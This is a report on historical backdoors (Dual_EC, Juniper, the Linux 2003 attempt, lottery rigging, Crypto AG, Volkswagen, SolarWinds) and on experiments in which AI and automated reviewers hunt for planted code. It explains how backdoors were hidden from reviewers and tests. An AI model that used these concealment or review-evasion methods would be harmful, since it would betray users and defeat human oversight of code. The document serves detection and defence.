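Several people noticed the problem before the public did. Two researchers at Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had found the attack by January 2005. Certicom applied for a patent, but apparently nobody there told the ANSI group. Ferguson raised it with the group that year, according to Kelsey. NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted devices already using them to pass government certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their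 own. NIST added an appendix explaining how to do that, but the same document advised against it, and only products with NSA's points could be certified.

Kostyuk and Landau point out that NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but didn't ask whether someone could have corrupted it. That question was much easier to answer, and Shumow and Ferguson later did so in a few slides.

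Dual_EC was also hundreds or thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and its output was measurably biased. The Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen demonstrated the bias to NIST in March 2006, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved his attack in May. The obvious fix was to release far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the backdoor. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

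Shumow and Ferguson announced their attack in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They wrote on one slide that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor on purpose. They suggested discarding about half of each output, or making a new random Q for each copy of the generator. Bruce Schneier, the security writer, advised people not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and that it was not withdrawing the algorithm.

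Dual_EC remained in use after 2007, although most academic cryptographers considered it dead by the end of that year. Dozens of commercial software libraries included it, and it was the default generator in BSAFE, a widely used library from RSA Security. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default.

In September 2013 three news organisations published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *The New York Times* reported that NSA had engineered a weakness into a 2006 standard. Within days NIST reopened the standard for comment. It advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC that same month, and dropped the generator from its recommendations in April 2014. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, told an audience of cryptographers that there had been many reasons to reject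 or change the generator, but "we left it in."

### What is documented and what people infer

NSA's authorship is well documented. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) quotes Kelsey tracing P and Q to the generator's designers at NSA. The mathematics, the certification rule and Johnson's email are beyond dispute. The Snowden documents also describe a programme to influence commercial encryption standards.

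The documents point to Dual_EC without naming it. The *Times* article referred to a flaw that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007, a description that fits only Dual_EC. It also quoted a memo that called the standardisation effort "a challenge in finesse". People infer from all this that NSA chose Q to have a backdoor, kept d, and used it, though nobody has published d.

Richard George, a senior NSA official until 2011, gave an innocent explanation in a 2014 talk. He said the agency wanted Dual_EC in the standard only for its own devices, that he had expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow, and that others were free to use their own parameters. This explanation fits poorly with the certification rule, and much worse with NSA paying RSA to make Dual_EC the default. Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from NSA on either point.

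George also said he had challenged critics to put in their own parameters and show that the attack worked in real life, and that no one had. But Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others had posted such a test the month before. They replaced the points in four encryption libraries and recovered the generator's state from ordinary web connections. On a small research cluster, this took about two seconds for one version of BSAFE and about three hours for the hardest case in Microsoft's library. The fourth library, the certified version of OpenSSL, failed its own self-test whenever Dual_EC was switched on, which suggests that nobody had ever used Dual_EC there. The researchers had to repair the library before they could attack it.

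A March 2007 revision of the standard shows how hard it is to infer intent from a technical change. The original standard let users mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. In many practical situations, this broke the link between a visible output and the next state, and so disabled the backdoor. The revised version updated the state once more at the end of every request, which restored the link. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone later stole the state. That is a real concern, though Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster way to address it.

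The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that with suspected backdoors "you never really get absolute proof", because some innocent explanation will always more or less fit. Other writers, such as Cook (2026) in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, state without this caveat that NSA inserted a backdoor. The evidence is strong, but it consists of memos, payments and an unexplained veto. An examiner who had just the standard would have learned only that a backdoor was possible. Dual_EC is therefore a deniable backdoor, as Thomas and Francillon use the term. It stayed in the standard for six years after experts publicly explained how the backdoor could work.

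### Juniper's 2008 release

Juniper's NetScreen devices combined a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between sites such as a branch office and headquarters. Customers included major banks, telecommunications companies and the US Department of Defense. Juniper added Dual_EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, in version 6.2, which it released in October 2008.

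According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), Juniper's engineers knew that some experts suspected Dual_EC had a backdoor, but they added it because the Department of Defense made it a condition of certain future contracts. Bloomberg's sources were a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all unnamed. The department declined to discuss the matter.

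Juniper appeared to take two precautions. It used its own Q in place of NSA's, and it used Dual_EC only to supply seeds (starting values) for an older generator called X9.31, whose output the device would then use. An attacker who knew d would never see the raw Dual_EC output they needed to multiply by d.

Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found that the second precaution never worked. They had no source code, so they reconstructed the program from the firmware and compared dozens of versions spanning nearly a decade. A later account of the same research, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, lists five relevant changes in version 6.2. The middle column below gives the ordinary reason a reviewer might have assumed for each change. Juniper has never explained the changes.

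| Change in version 6.2 | Plausible ordinary reason | Value to someone who knows d |
|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC supplies the seeds for X9.31 | NIST had approved it, and a customer wanted it | Puts Dual_EC in the device |
| X9.31 gets a new seed at every request, instead of every 10,000 | Fresh seeds seem safer | Runs the faulty code below every time |
| A loop counter and an output buffer become global variables, shared between functions | A common programming shortcut | X9.31 never runs, and raw Dual_EC output leaves the device |
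| Nonces grow from 20 bytes to 32 | The VPN protocol allows anything from 8 to 256 | Shows 30 bytes of a point, when the attack needs about 26 |
| The device prepares nonces in advance, ahead of keys | Connections open faster | One recorded connection is often enough |

The fault arose because two functions shared a counter. The main function set the counter to zero and then called another function to fetch a new seed. That function filled a 32-byte buffer with Dual_EC output, copied the seed out of it, and left the counter at 32. The main function was then supposed to fill the same buffer with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, for as long as the counter was below 32. Because the counter was already at 32, this loop never ran, and the device used the Dual_EC output still in the buffer.

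In version 6.1, the same loop worked because the counter was a local variable that no other function could change. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in this short routine read it without finding one, until Willem Pinckaers spotted the shared counter. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for government use also missed it. Finding the bug required noticing that a different function changed the counter.

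The code also obscured the order in which the device generated nonces and keys. The device filled queues of both in advance, starting with the nonces. In a simple example after start-up, a connection would use the generator's first output as its nonce and its fifth as its key. This order matters because an attacker who knows the generator's state can predict later outputs but not recover earlier ones. The code that opens a VPN connection writes the key material into the message before the nonce, so a reader would conclude that the key was generated first and was safe.

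Together, these changes in one release look suspicious, though they are not entirely independent. Version 6.1 generated random numbers 20 bytes at a time and sent 20-byte nonces. Version 6.2 used 32 bytes for both, so the longer nonces may just have followed from the new generator. Bernstein and colleagues describe a similar oddity in a proposed web-encryption feature called Extended Random, which had no sound security purpose and would have made Dual_EC easier to exploit. As far as Checkoway and colleagues can tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes, but no one can tell from the firmware whether someone steered those engineers.

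### A test on a real device

The researchers then bought a Juniper SSG 550M, a VPN device that ran ScreenOS. They couldn't try the attack with the Q already in the firmware because they didn't know the matching d, so they generated their own d and Q. They put this Q into version 6.3.0r12, adjusted the built-in self-test and the checksum to match, and installed the modified firmware.

In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, researchers set up three VPN gateways with different protocol versions and login methods, connected to each with ordinary VPN software, and recorded the traffic. They decrypted each of the three connections using only its own packets.

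In the older version of the protocol, the two sides could mix a shared password into the key. An attacker would then have had to guess the password as well, so a strong one would have kept the traffic safe. The newer version dropped this use of the password and was easier to attack.

### The swap of 2012

Between 2008 and 2012, anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could have read much of this VPN traffic. Juniper has never described how it made Q, so it is unknown whether anyone knew that d. NSA's d would not have worked, because it belongs to a different Q. NSA could have read this traffic only if it had obtained the d for Juniper's Q or influenced the choice of Q, and there is no public evidence that it did either.

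Releases from August and September 2012 contain a different Q. Someone had replaced its first coordinate, a 32-byte number, in Juniper's source code and changed the expected answer in the self-test so that the device would still pass. They made no other significant changes, because the code already contained everything else the backdoor needed. Juniper then distributed the new constant in its official updates for more than three years.

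Someone also planted a much cruder backdoor, a fixed password, disguised as debugging code, that gave administrator access to any affected device. It worked independently of the Dual_EC backdoor. Bloomberg dates it to 2014, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* dates it to before an April 2013 release.

In October 2013, after the Snowden stories, Juniper published a note to reassure its customers. Juniper said that ScreenOS used its own points and that X9.31 processed the output. Both statements were false by then, because ScreenOS was shipping with the intruders' Q and X9.31 had not run since 2008. Juniper probably believed both, but a single test of whether X9.31 ever ran would have shown that the second was false.

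### Disclosure and blame

On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. It warned that there was no way to detect whether anyone had used the VPN backdoor. Logging in with the password would leave a trace in the device's log, but a skilled intruder could delete it. Researchers compared the patched firmware with the old version and quickly found both changes. Juniper's first repair restored its old Q but kept the arrangement that had made the swap so useful. After the press covered the researchers' results, Juniper promised to remove Dual_EC altogether.

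Members of Congress led by Senator Wyden asked for an explanation in 2020. In its reply, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed what it believed was "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had gained the ability to read and change the ScreenOS source code and had bypassed the measures protecting the code's integrity. Juniper also wrote that Dual_EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may be true of how the hackers got in, but it leaves out that Dual_EC then let them plant a VPN backdoor by changing only one number. Juniper's only explanation for choosing Dual_EC was that it, like other large companies, relied heavily on NIST's standards.

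In 2021, Bloomberg identified the hackers as APT 5, a group it linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Juniper had noticed the 2012 break-in at the time and knew that the hackers had taken a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, but it thought they were stealing trade secrets. It didn't realise that they had soon come back, reached the server where it prepared new versions, and edited the code. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. The US government had published no assessment, according to the news site CyberScoop. NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report about the affair, but later said that it couldn't find the report.

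### "Nobody but us"

NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a method of access that only the agency can use. Governments like the idea because they hope to read a suspect's messages without weakening everyone else's protection. In 1993 NSA proposed an encryption chip based on this idea, called Clipper, with copies of users' keys encrypted under a key known to the government. Critics of such schemes have mostly worried that someone would steal the government's key.

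Dual_EC meets the NOBUS requirement about as well as any design could, since someone who knows everything about it except d still can't use the backdoor. The Juniper intruders replaced the generator's constant Q with one for which they knew the corresponding secret, so they didn't need to steal d or solve a hard mathematical problem. Green had not anticipated this, and Muffett's *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming* reproduces Green's account of how cryptographers had overlooked it.

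Intruders who can edit source code could put a backdoor into any product, but adding a hidden way to decrypt VPN traffic to a clean product would normally take extensive changes, each of which a colleague might notice. Here the intruders had to change only Q, a constant that already looked random. Nobody without the matching d can distinguish the new Q's output from the old one's, so no test of the random numbers could have revealed the swap. Comparing the source code with an earlier copy would have shown it immediately, provided someone was keeping track of where Q came from.

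### The seeds of the NIST curves

Dual_EC gave cryptographers good reason to distrust unexplained numbers from NSA. The obvious ones to distrust were the seeds used to generate a family of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. These curves now protect much of the web, and they include P-256, the curve on which Dual_EC itself runs. Each seed was an arbitrary number, which the designers hashed to set one of a curve's coefficients. NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

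The hash prevented NSA from choosing a curve directly, but NSA could have tried many seeds and kept one it liked. That would have been useful only if NSA knew of a rare class of weak curves that nobody else had discovered. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how a designer with about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds could have found a curve in a hypothetical class of this kind.

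Bernstein, Chou and colleagues had already argued more generally, in *How to manipulate curve standards* (2014), that the difficulty of sabotaging a standard in this way depends on which explanations for its constants the public will accept. A designer has far more freedom to choose the constants if the public accepts "we picked a random seed" than if the seed must be derived by a fixed rule.

*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that the seeds for the curves came from an ordinary random-number function that programmers had on their computers in the 1990s, initialized with the clock time. Anthropic's AI model Claude had found this. The usual story had been that Jerry Solinas of NSA made the seeds by hashing a joke about himself and a colleague deserving a raise, then forgot the exact words, and people had spent years trying to guess them.

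In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that he rewrote the procedure himself and got the published seeds, three years after he offered a reward for the answer. The P-256 seed was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC.

About half of the seeds that would have produced acceptable curves never appeared in the standards, including an earlier one from the P-256 run, and nobody has worked out why. A bug may be the reason, since checking a curve was difficult in 1997. Valsorda made a generous allowance for these missing seeds when he estimated how many options NSA could have had. If NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years as the starting time, and then any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits. Bernstein and Lange's method requires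 about a trillion times more.

People had less reason to suspect the NIST curves than Dual_EC. Shumow and Ferguson showed how whoever chose Q could read other people's traffic, and they demonstrated it with a Q of their own. Nobody had an attack on the NIST curves, only the suspicion that NSA might know one. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that if NSA had known of a weakness in 1997, someone else would probably have found it by then, and Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted the curves. Yet the doubts lasted for years, and Valsorda thinks they damaged confidence in sound cryptography. A sentence in the original standard about the clock and the random-number function would have prevented most of this.

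## Other recorded cases and how they came to light

Lottery machines, diplomats' cipher machines and diesel cars have also contained deliberately hidden functions. Unlike in the XZ Utils and Juniper cases, the planter was either an employee acting for himself or a company acting against its own customers. The 2003 attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel and the 2020 SolarWinds attack were both break-ins, but they came to light in very different ways.

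### Linux, 2003

In 2003 the master copy of the Linux kernel's source code was kept in a system called BitKeeper. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so BitMover, the company that made it, also published a copy in an older system, CVS. On 4 November someone changed the CVS copy without touching the master. The change added two lines to a function called wait4 and carried the name of a trusted developer, who said he had nothing to do with it.

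The new lines would have given full control of the machine to any program that called wait4 with a certain combination of options. The options were the trigger, and ordinary programs had no reason to combine them. The code looked like an error check that returned an error if a program used those options and its user ID was zero, the ID of root, the account that is allowed to do anything. But in C, "== 0" tests whether a value is zero, while "= 0" sets it to zero. The new code had only one equals sign, so it set the user ID to zero and made the program root. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* notes that even an expert could take the lines for harmless on a casual reading.

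Every night BitMover's computers compared the public copy with an internal one and emailed the staff about any difference. Larry McVoy, who ran the company, saw the alert the next morning and told the kernel's mailing list that it was "not a big deal" (McVoy, 2003, *BK2CVS problem*). Another subscriber asked to see the changed lines, and McVoy posted them. Twenty-five minutes later a reader pointed out that they looked like a backdoor, and McVoy replied that he had missed that.

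BitMover had installed such checks three months earlier because users had complained that some files in the CVS copy were out of date, as McVoy (2003) explained in *BK2CVS problem (fixed)*.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said the change could not have reached an official release, because changes came to him only by email or through BitKeeper. But Theodore Ts'o thought a Linux distribution building from the CVS copy might have picked it up, and McVoy thought a developer working from that copy could have sent it to Torvalds inside an otherwise innocent patch. The last safeguard would then have been a person reading the patch, and McVoy had just read those two lines without seeing the problem.

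Someone had apparently broken into the CVS server, but nobody has publicly established who.

### Eddie Tipton's lottery machines

Eddie Tipton was the information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for 33 US states. He also wrote the software for the computers that drew the winning numbers. An unmodified machine seeded an ordinary pseudorandom number generator with a reading from a Geiger counter.

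Tipton altered one file so that the machine behaved differently when three conditions held. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Freymiller, 2016), a Wisconsin investigator's sworn statement, it had to be the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, a Wednesday or a Saturday, and after eight in the evening. The program then ignored the Geiger counter and calculated its seed from things Tipton knew, such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game. On average, the conditions held less than once a year. A million tests on any other day would have produced genuinely random numbers.

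Before a rigged draw, Tipton set the clock on a test computer to the date and time of the draw and ran the program over and over. According to Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery*, this cut the number of possible results of one Iowa game from almost 11 million to a few hundred. Tipton wrote the results down, and his brother or a friend bought the tickets.

An outside firm had checked the generator's code, but the file on Wisconsin's machines was not the one the association had submitted. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told investigators that Tipton said he had compiled the software on camera while an auditor watched online, and had put in his own file. By this account, the file had the same size and checksum (a short number calculated from a file to reveal changes) as the real one. Examiners who later compared the two files could tell them apart, so either the account is wrong or the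 auditors relied on a weak checksum that different files can share.

Tipton was caught because of a lottery prize he couldn't safely collect. In December 2010 he bought a ticket worth $16.5 million at a petrol station in Des Moines. Months later, a Canadian lawyer told the Iowa Lottery that he himself had bought the ticket, but he described clothes that didn't match the shop's video and then admitted he was acting for someone else. Less than two hours before the one-year deadline, a law firm presented the ticket for a trust that was traced to a company in Belize. The state opened an investigation, which made no progress until October 2014, when investigators published the video and lottery staff in Maine and Iowa recognised Tipton's voice.

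A jury convicted him in July 2015, although prosecutors wrongly thought he had used a USB stick to plant a program that later deleted itself. They had no digital evidence because the computers he had worked on were wiped or gone, as Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal* reported. Three retired machines later turned up in locked storage in Wisconsin. Examiners recreated the conditions of four past draws on them and got the same numbers, including those that had won Rhodes a $2 million jackpot in 2007.

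The Iowa Supreme Court overturned Tipton's first conviction because the investigation had taken too long, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. By then he had agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge, and in August 2017 a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years. Investigators had arrested Tipton a year before they found his backdoor, whereas in the Linux case the backdoor was found within a day but the person who planted it was never caught.

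### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 it secretly belonged to the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) told the story using a classified CIA history and a parallel German account.

The arrangement began before the purchase. In 1951 the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American cryptographer William Friedman reached what National Security Archive (2020) calls a "gentlemen's understanding" over dinner in Washington. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. By 1967 the company was selling an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

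Such a machine generates a long stream of random-looking characters and combines it with the message. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a designer could make the stream look endless but repeat fairly soon. A code-breaker who lines up two pieces of text enciphered with the same characters can cancel those characters out, and what remains is much easier to solve. At times this cut the work from months to seconds. The backdoor needed no trigger, because the machine was weak all the time, much as Dual_EC was. The company always made at least two versions of a product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else, though many of its employees did not know this.

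It is hard to say when Crypto AG was found out. Papers released in the 1970s revealed Hagelin's correspondence with Friedman, and the Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they distrusted it. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, who didn't know the equipment was rigged, and the press took an interest. Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned the firm.

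Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, found that the service kept this from the country's political leaders. The service also began collecting technical details to read the traffic itself, so, as with Juniper, a backdoor built for one party ended up serving another.

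The committee believes the Swiss government never received weak machines. It notes that Swiss officials could test the devices they bought and influence their design, which few foreign customers could have done.

When the CIA history leaked in 2020, Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that it "isn't really news". People had indeed suspected the company for decades, but it kept selling until 2018, about 25 years after the arrest in Iran, and more than a dozen countries were still using its products when the story came out.

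### Volkswagen

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect an official emissions test. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can run for twenty minutes without anyone turning the steering wheel, which rarely happens on a road. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength only when the readings matched a test. The rest of the time it ran them at reduced strength, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

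Volkswagen's code was a backdoor only in a loose sense, since it served the manufacturer without the owners' knowledge but didn't let anyone into the car. It was concealed in the opposite way to Tipton's code, which was harmless except on a few evenings. Volkswagen's did harm nearly all the time and stopped during inspections.

In this case, the company itself planted the hidden function. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that supervisors in engine development had commissioned the software around 2006, after realising that their new diesel engine could not meet the coming American emissions limits. Some cars later developed faults, and engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, so they added the steering-wheel check to help the software recognise tests more reliably. Like Jia Tan with the Valgrind errors, they were fixing a hidden function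 that had begun to cause noticeable side effects.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions deception by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped to use American models to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean. In 2013 it paid a team at West Virginia University to measure three cars on Californian roads, with equipment in the boot. The two Volkswagens passed in the laboratory but emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit on the road, a discrepancy the team found without seeing any code. California's regulator then pressed the company for more than a year, while Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed repair. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

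### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2019 intruders got into the company's systems. That autumn they rehearsed by adding a harmless change to a release, and apparently nobody noticed. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The intruders then put a program on the machines that built Orion. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate, found that the program waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a version with the backdoor in it, and put the original back when the build finished. SolarWinds signed the finished product as genuine, and up to 18,000 customers installed it from March 2020.

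The backdoor stayed dormant on a customer's network for up to two weeks and checked for certain security tools before contacting a server that the intruders controlled. The intruders eventually chose about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies to pursue.

One of these was FireEye, a security company. In late 2020 its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for approving logins to an employee's account without the employee's knowledge. They traced the intrusion to FireEye's Orion server, and that December its analysts took the installed program apart and found the backdoor. The US Department of Justice had come close to finding it earlier. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the department saw strange traffic from an Orion server in May 2020 and asked SolarWinds for help. The company's engineers found no flaw in their code, possibly because they were reading the source in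 the repository, which did not contain the backdoor.

### The cases side by side

The times in the table run from first use or release to public exposure, with two exceptions. The Linux change never reached a release, and the time for the lottery machines ends when the code was discovered.

| Case | Planter | Hiding place | Trigger | Time undetected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | Unknown intruder using a developer's name | A secondary copy of the source | An odd combination of options | About a day | Automatic comparison with another copy |
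| Lottery machines | Employee acting for himself | A file swapped for the submitted one | Three dates, on two weekdays, after 8 p.m. | 10 years | A suspicious prize claim, then a surviving machine |
| Crypto AG | The company, for its secret owners | The cipher design | None | 53 years, with strong suspicion after about 25 | An arrest, then leaked documents |
| Volkswagen | The company | Engine software | Always on, except during tests | 7 years | Measurements on the road |
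| SolarWinds | State intruders | The build process | A delay, then a command from outside | 9 months | A customer investigating its own break-in |
| XZ Utils | Infiltrator | Test files and the release archive | The attacker's signed key | 5 weeks | A slow login |
| Juniper, 2012 change | Intruders | One constant in the source | None | 3 years | The company's own code review |

People outside the organisation that made the product exposed five of the seven cases. Only Juniper says it found the backdoor by reviewing its own code, and that took three years. The quickest detection was in the Linux case, through a routine automated comparison.

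Inspection did so badly partly because inspectors often examined something other than what people used. The lottery association submitted one file and its machines ran another. SolarWinds' repository didn't match its product, and the XZ Utils repository didn't match its release archive. Greater skill would not have helped an inspector who had only the clean version. Comparing the two versions would have helped in all three cases, and it worked for Linux. It would not have helped with Volkswagen or Crypto AG, because the company itself put the hidden function in the official version.

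Ordinary testing rarely triggered a hidden function. The West Virginia researchers did see one at work by driving the cars, but only because Volkswagen's software misbehaved in normal use. The lottery machines' hidden code took effect only on certain evenings, and nobody happened to test a machine on one of them.

### Cases that never reach the table

We can't tell from seven discoveries how many backdoors insiders have planted. Investigators may have found all seven that existed, or only one in a hundred of seven hundred. Banerjee makes this point about states that sabotage each other's technology, arguing that we never hear about the most successful operations because victims dislike publicity and attackers have no reason to advertise.

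The column of times has the same problem. Suppose there are a hundred backdoors, and people find twenty within two years and never find the rest. A table of known cases would then include none that lasted more than two years, and readers might conclude that backdoors don't last. The 53 years listed for Crypto AG show that a backdoor can last far longer.

The table also leaves out attacks that failed early. When a reviewer rejects a strange patch, no court case follows and usually no article, even if the patch was an attack. The Linux attempt is known in such detail because it happened on a public mailing list. So the table probably understates both how much routine review catches and how many backdoors survive it, though by how much is unknown. "Five of the seven" describes a few famous, well-documented cases and shouldn't be read as a rate.

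The lucky discoveries may also owe more to the attackers' carelessness than to good defences. The XZ Utils backdoor slowed down logins and the SolarWinds intruders went after a security company, mistakes that a more careful attacker could avoid.

Even a carefully made backdoor can be exposed, though. Tipton's code had no known malfunction, and he was caught because somebody had to present the ticket. A backdoor that requires its owner to collect money or break into a network leaves traces outside the product. Crypto AG's owners and whoever held the secret behind Juniper's altered constant only had to listen to traffic, which left no such traces. Those two cases came to light only through people talking or somebody reading the source. If backdoors of this kind are the hardest to notice, they are also the most likely to be missing from the table.

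Better records of real incidents would fill some of these gaps, but they can't provide a detection rate, because normally only the people who planted the backdoors know how many there were.

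## Experiments that planted backdoors in code and chips

In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The competing systems found 54 of them, or 77%, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. No one knows how many unplanted flaws the code contained, so, as with the recorded backdoors, the share found can't be calculated.

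An experimenter who plants backdoors can count how many a search misses and, by mixing in clean products, how many false alarms it raises. But the experiments are less realistic than real attacks. The flaws DARPA used were ordinary programming mistakes, and most researchers who plant backdoors spend far less effort on disguise than Jia Tan did. People also usually search, or run programs to search, knowing there may be something to find.

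### Flawed patches for Linux

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel developers would accept "hypocrite commits", small patches that fix a minor fault and quietly introduce a worse one. The reviewers did not know about the experiment. Wu and Lu's paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, covered only patches that changed a few lines and added no features.

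In August 2020 the Linux kernel's developers received five patches from two Gmail accounts under false names. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the resulting paper and later investigated it. Its statement, IEEE S&P (2021), accounts for all five patches. One had nothing to do with the study and was sent from the wrong account by accident. Another turned out to be correct, and the developers accepted it. The other three contained bugs, and the developers rejected them, though not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) gives a slightly different tally, in which four patches belonged to the study and none got past review, but by either count no flawed patch reached Linux.

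Three attempts are far too few to estimate a detection rate. If the reviewers rejected the patches for reasons other than the planted flaws, the attempts also don't show that review works. Four peer reviewers rated the paper among the top 5% of submissions, but the conference's committee later concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims and that its description of the patches was misleading in places.

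The ethical objection was that the developers had never agreed to take part and nobody debriefed them afterwards. The University of Minnesota researchers explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. The university's ethics board ruled that the study was not human-subjects research, but only after the experiment was over, and the committee found that the board had received too little detail. The committee also thought a bug might have slipped into critical software by accident, and that a simulated project would have taught at least as much with much less risk. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper that April.

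By then a handful of fake patches had cast suspicion on years of honest work from the university, and the kernel's developers were rechecking its earlier contributions. A leading maintainer had written that people at the university had submitted patches in "bad faith". Machek (2021), replying on the kernel's mailing list to a report on the affair, objected that the university's 2021 patches had involved no deception, and asked whether the developers now owed an apology too.

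Researchers can't get human reviewers' consent to a test without telling them to expect a planted flaw, and reviewers who expect one read more carefully than usual. Experiments with automated reviewers avoid this problem and can repeat the same test hundreds of times.

### AI systems that look for planted code

Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, planted 208 attacks in ten open-source projects and wrote a working exploit for each to prove it was real. They then had six combinations of reviewing tool and language model look for the attacks. A catch counted only if the review identified what the attack made possible. When each attack arrived as a single proposed change, the weakest combination caught 42% and the strongest 79%. They did not measure how often the same tools object to harmless changes, so the 79% could come with many false alarms or few.

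In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own reviewing system on 63 changes with flaws taken from real bugs and incomplete repairs, and on 50 clean changes. With one language model, the system blocked 43 of the flawed changes and wrongly blocked five clean ones. With another, it blocked 49 flawed changes and four clean ones.

They also found that a reviewer can block a bad change for the wrong reason. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 flawed changes but pointed to the actual flaw in only 16. It did worst when the flaw was something missing, such as a check that a user owns the file they are asking for. It blocked 9 of 14 such changes and identified what was missing in 3. When a change was blocked for the wrong reason, whoever submitted it could fix what the reviewer had complained about and resubmit it with the real flaw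 still there.

Other tools compare a new version of a program with the previous one. Kokkonis and colleagues built one called Lily, which uses no language model. It feeds the program machine-generated inputs for ten minutes and records the program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not make on the same input. In the poisoned release of vsFTPd, this narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven suspicious ones.

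Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 programs, with both real and invented backdoors. It caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on single commits and 83% on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on clean commits and 4.3% on clean releases. Lily can only detect a backdoor that one of its inputs happens to trigger, so it would miss one whose trigger needs a secret key, like the one in XZ Utils. The record of which code the test reached would at least show that it never reached the code behind such a trigger.

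Customers often have only the compiled program. Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, inserted three kinds of malware into six open-source programs, behind triggers that normal use would not activate. A conventional tool listed the functions that had changed between two compiled versions. A language model then summarised each function, rated how sensitive its behaviour was, and used the highest-rated functions to classify the update as malicious or not. The best of three models caught 64% of the infected updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The method also picked out the functions that Jia Tan's backdoor had added to XZ Utils, although the model's training data may have included that case.

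The 98% depends heavily on the share of updates that were infected, which in this test was three-quarters (294 of 392). The overall figures imply about four false alarms among the 98 clean updates, or roughly 4%. If only one update in 10,000 had a backdoor, someone who checked 10,000 updates with this tool would get around 400 false alarms and have a 64% chance of catching the backdoored one.

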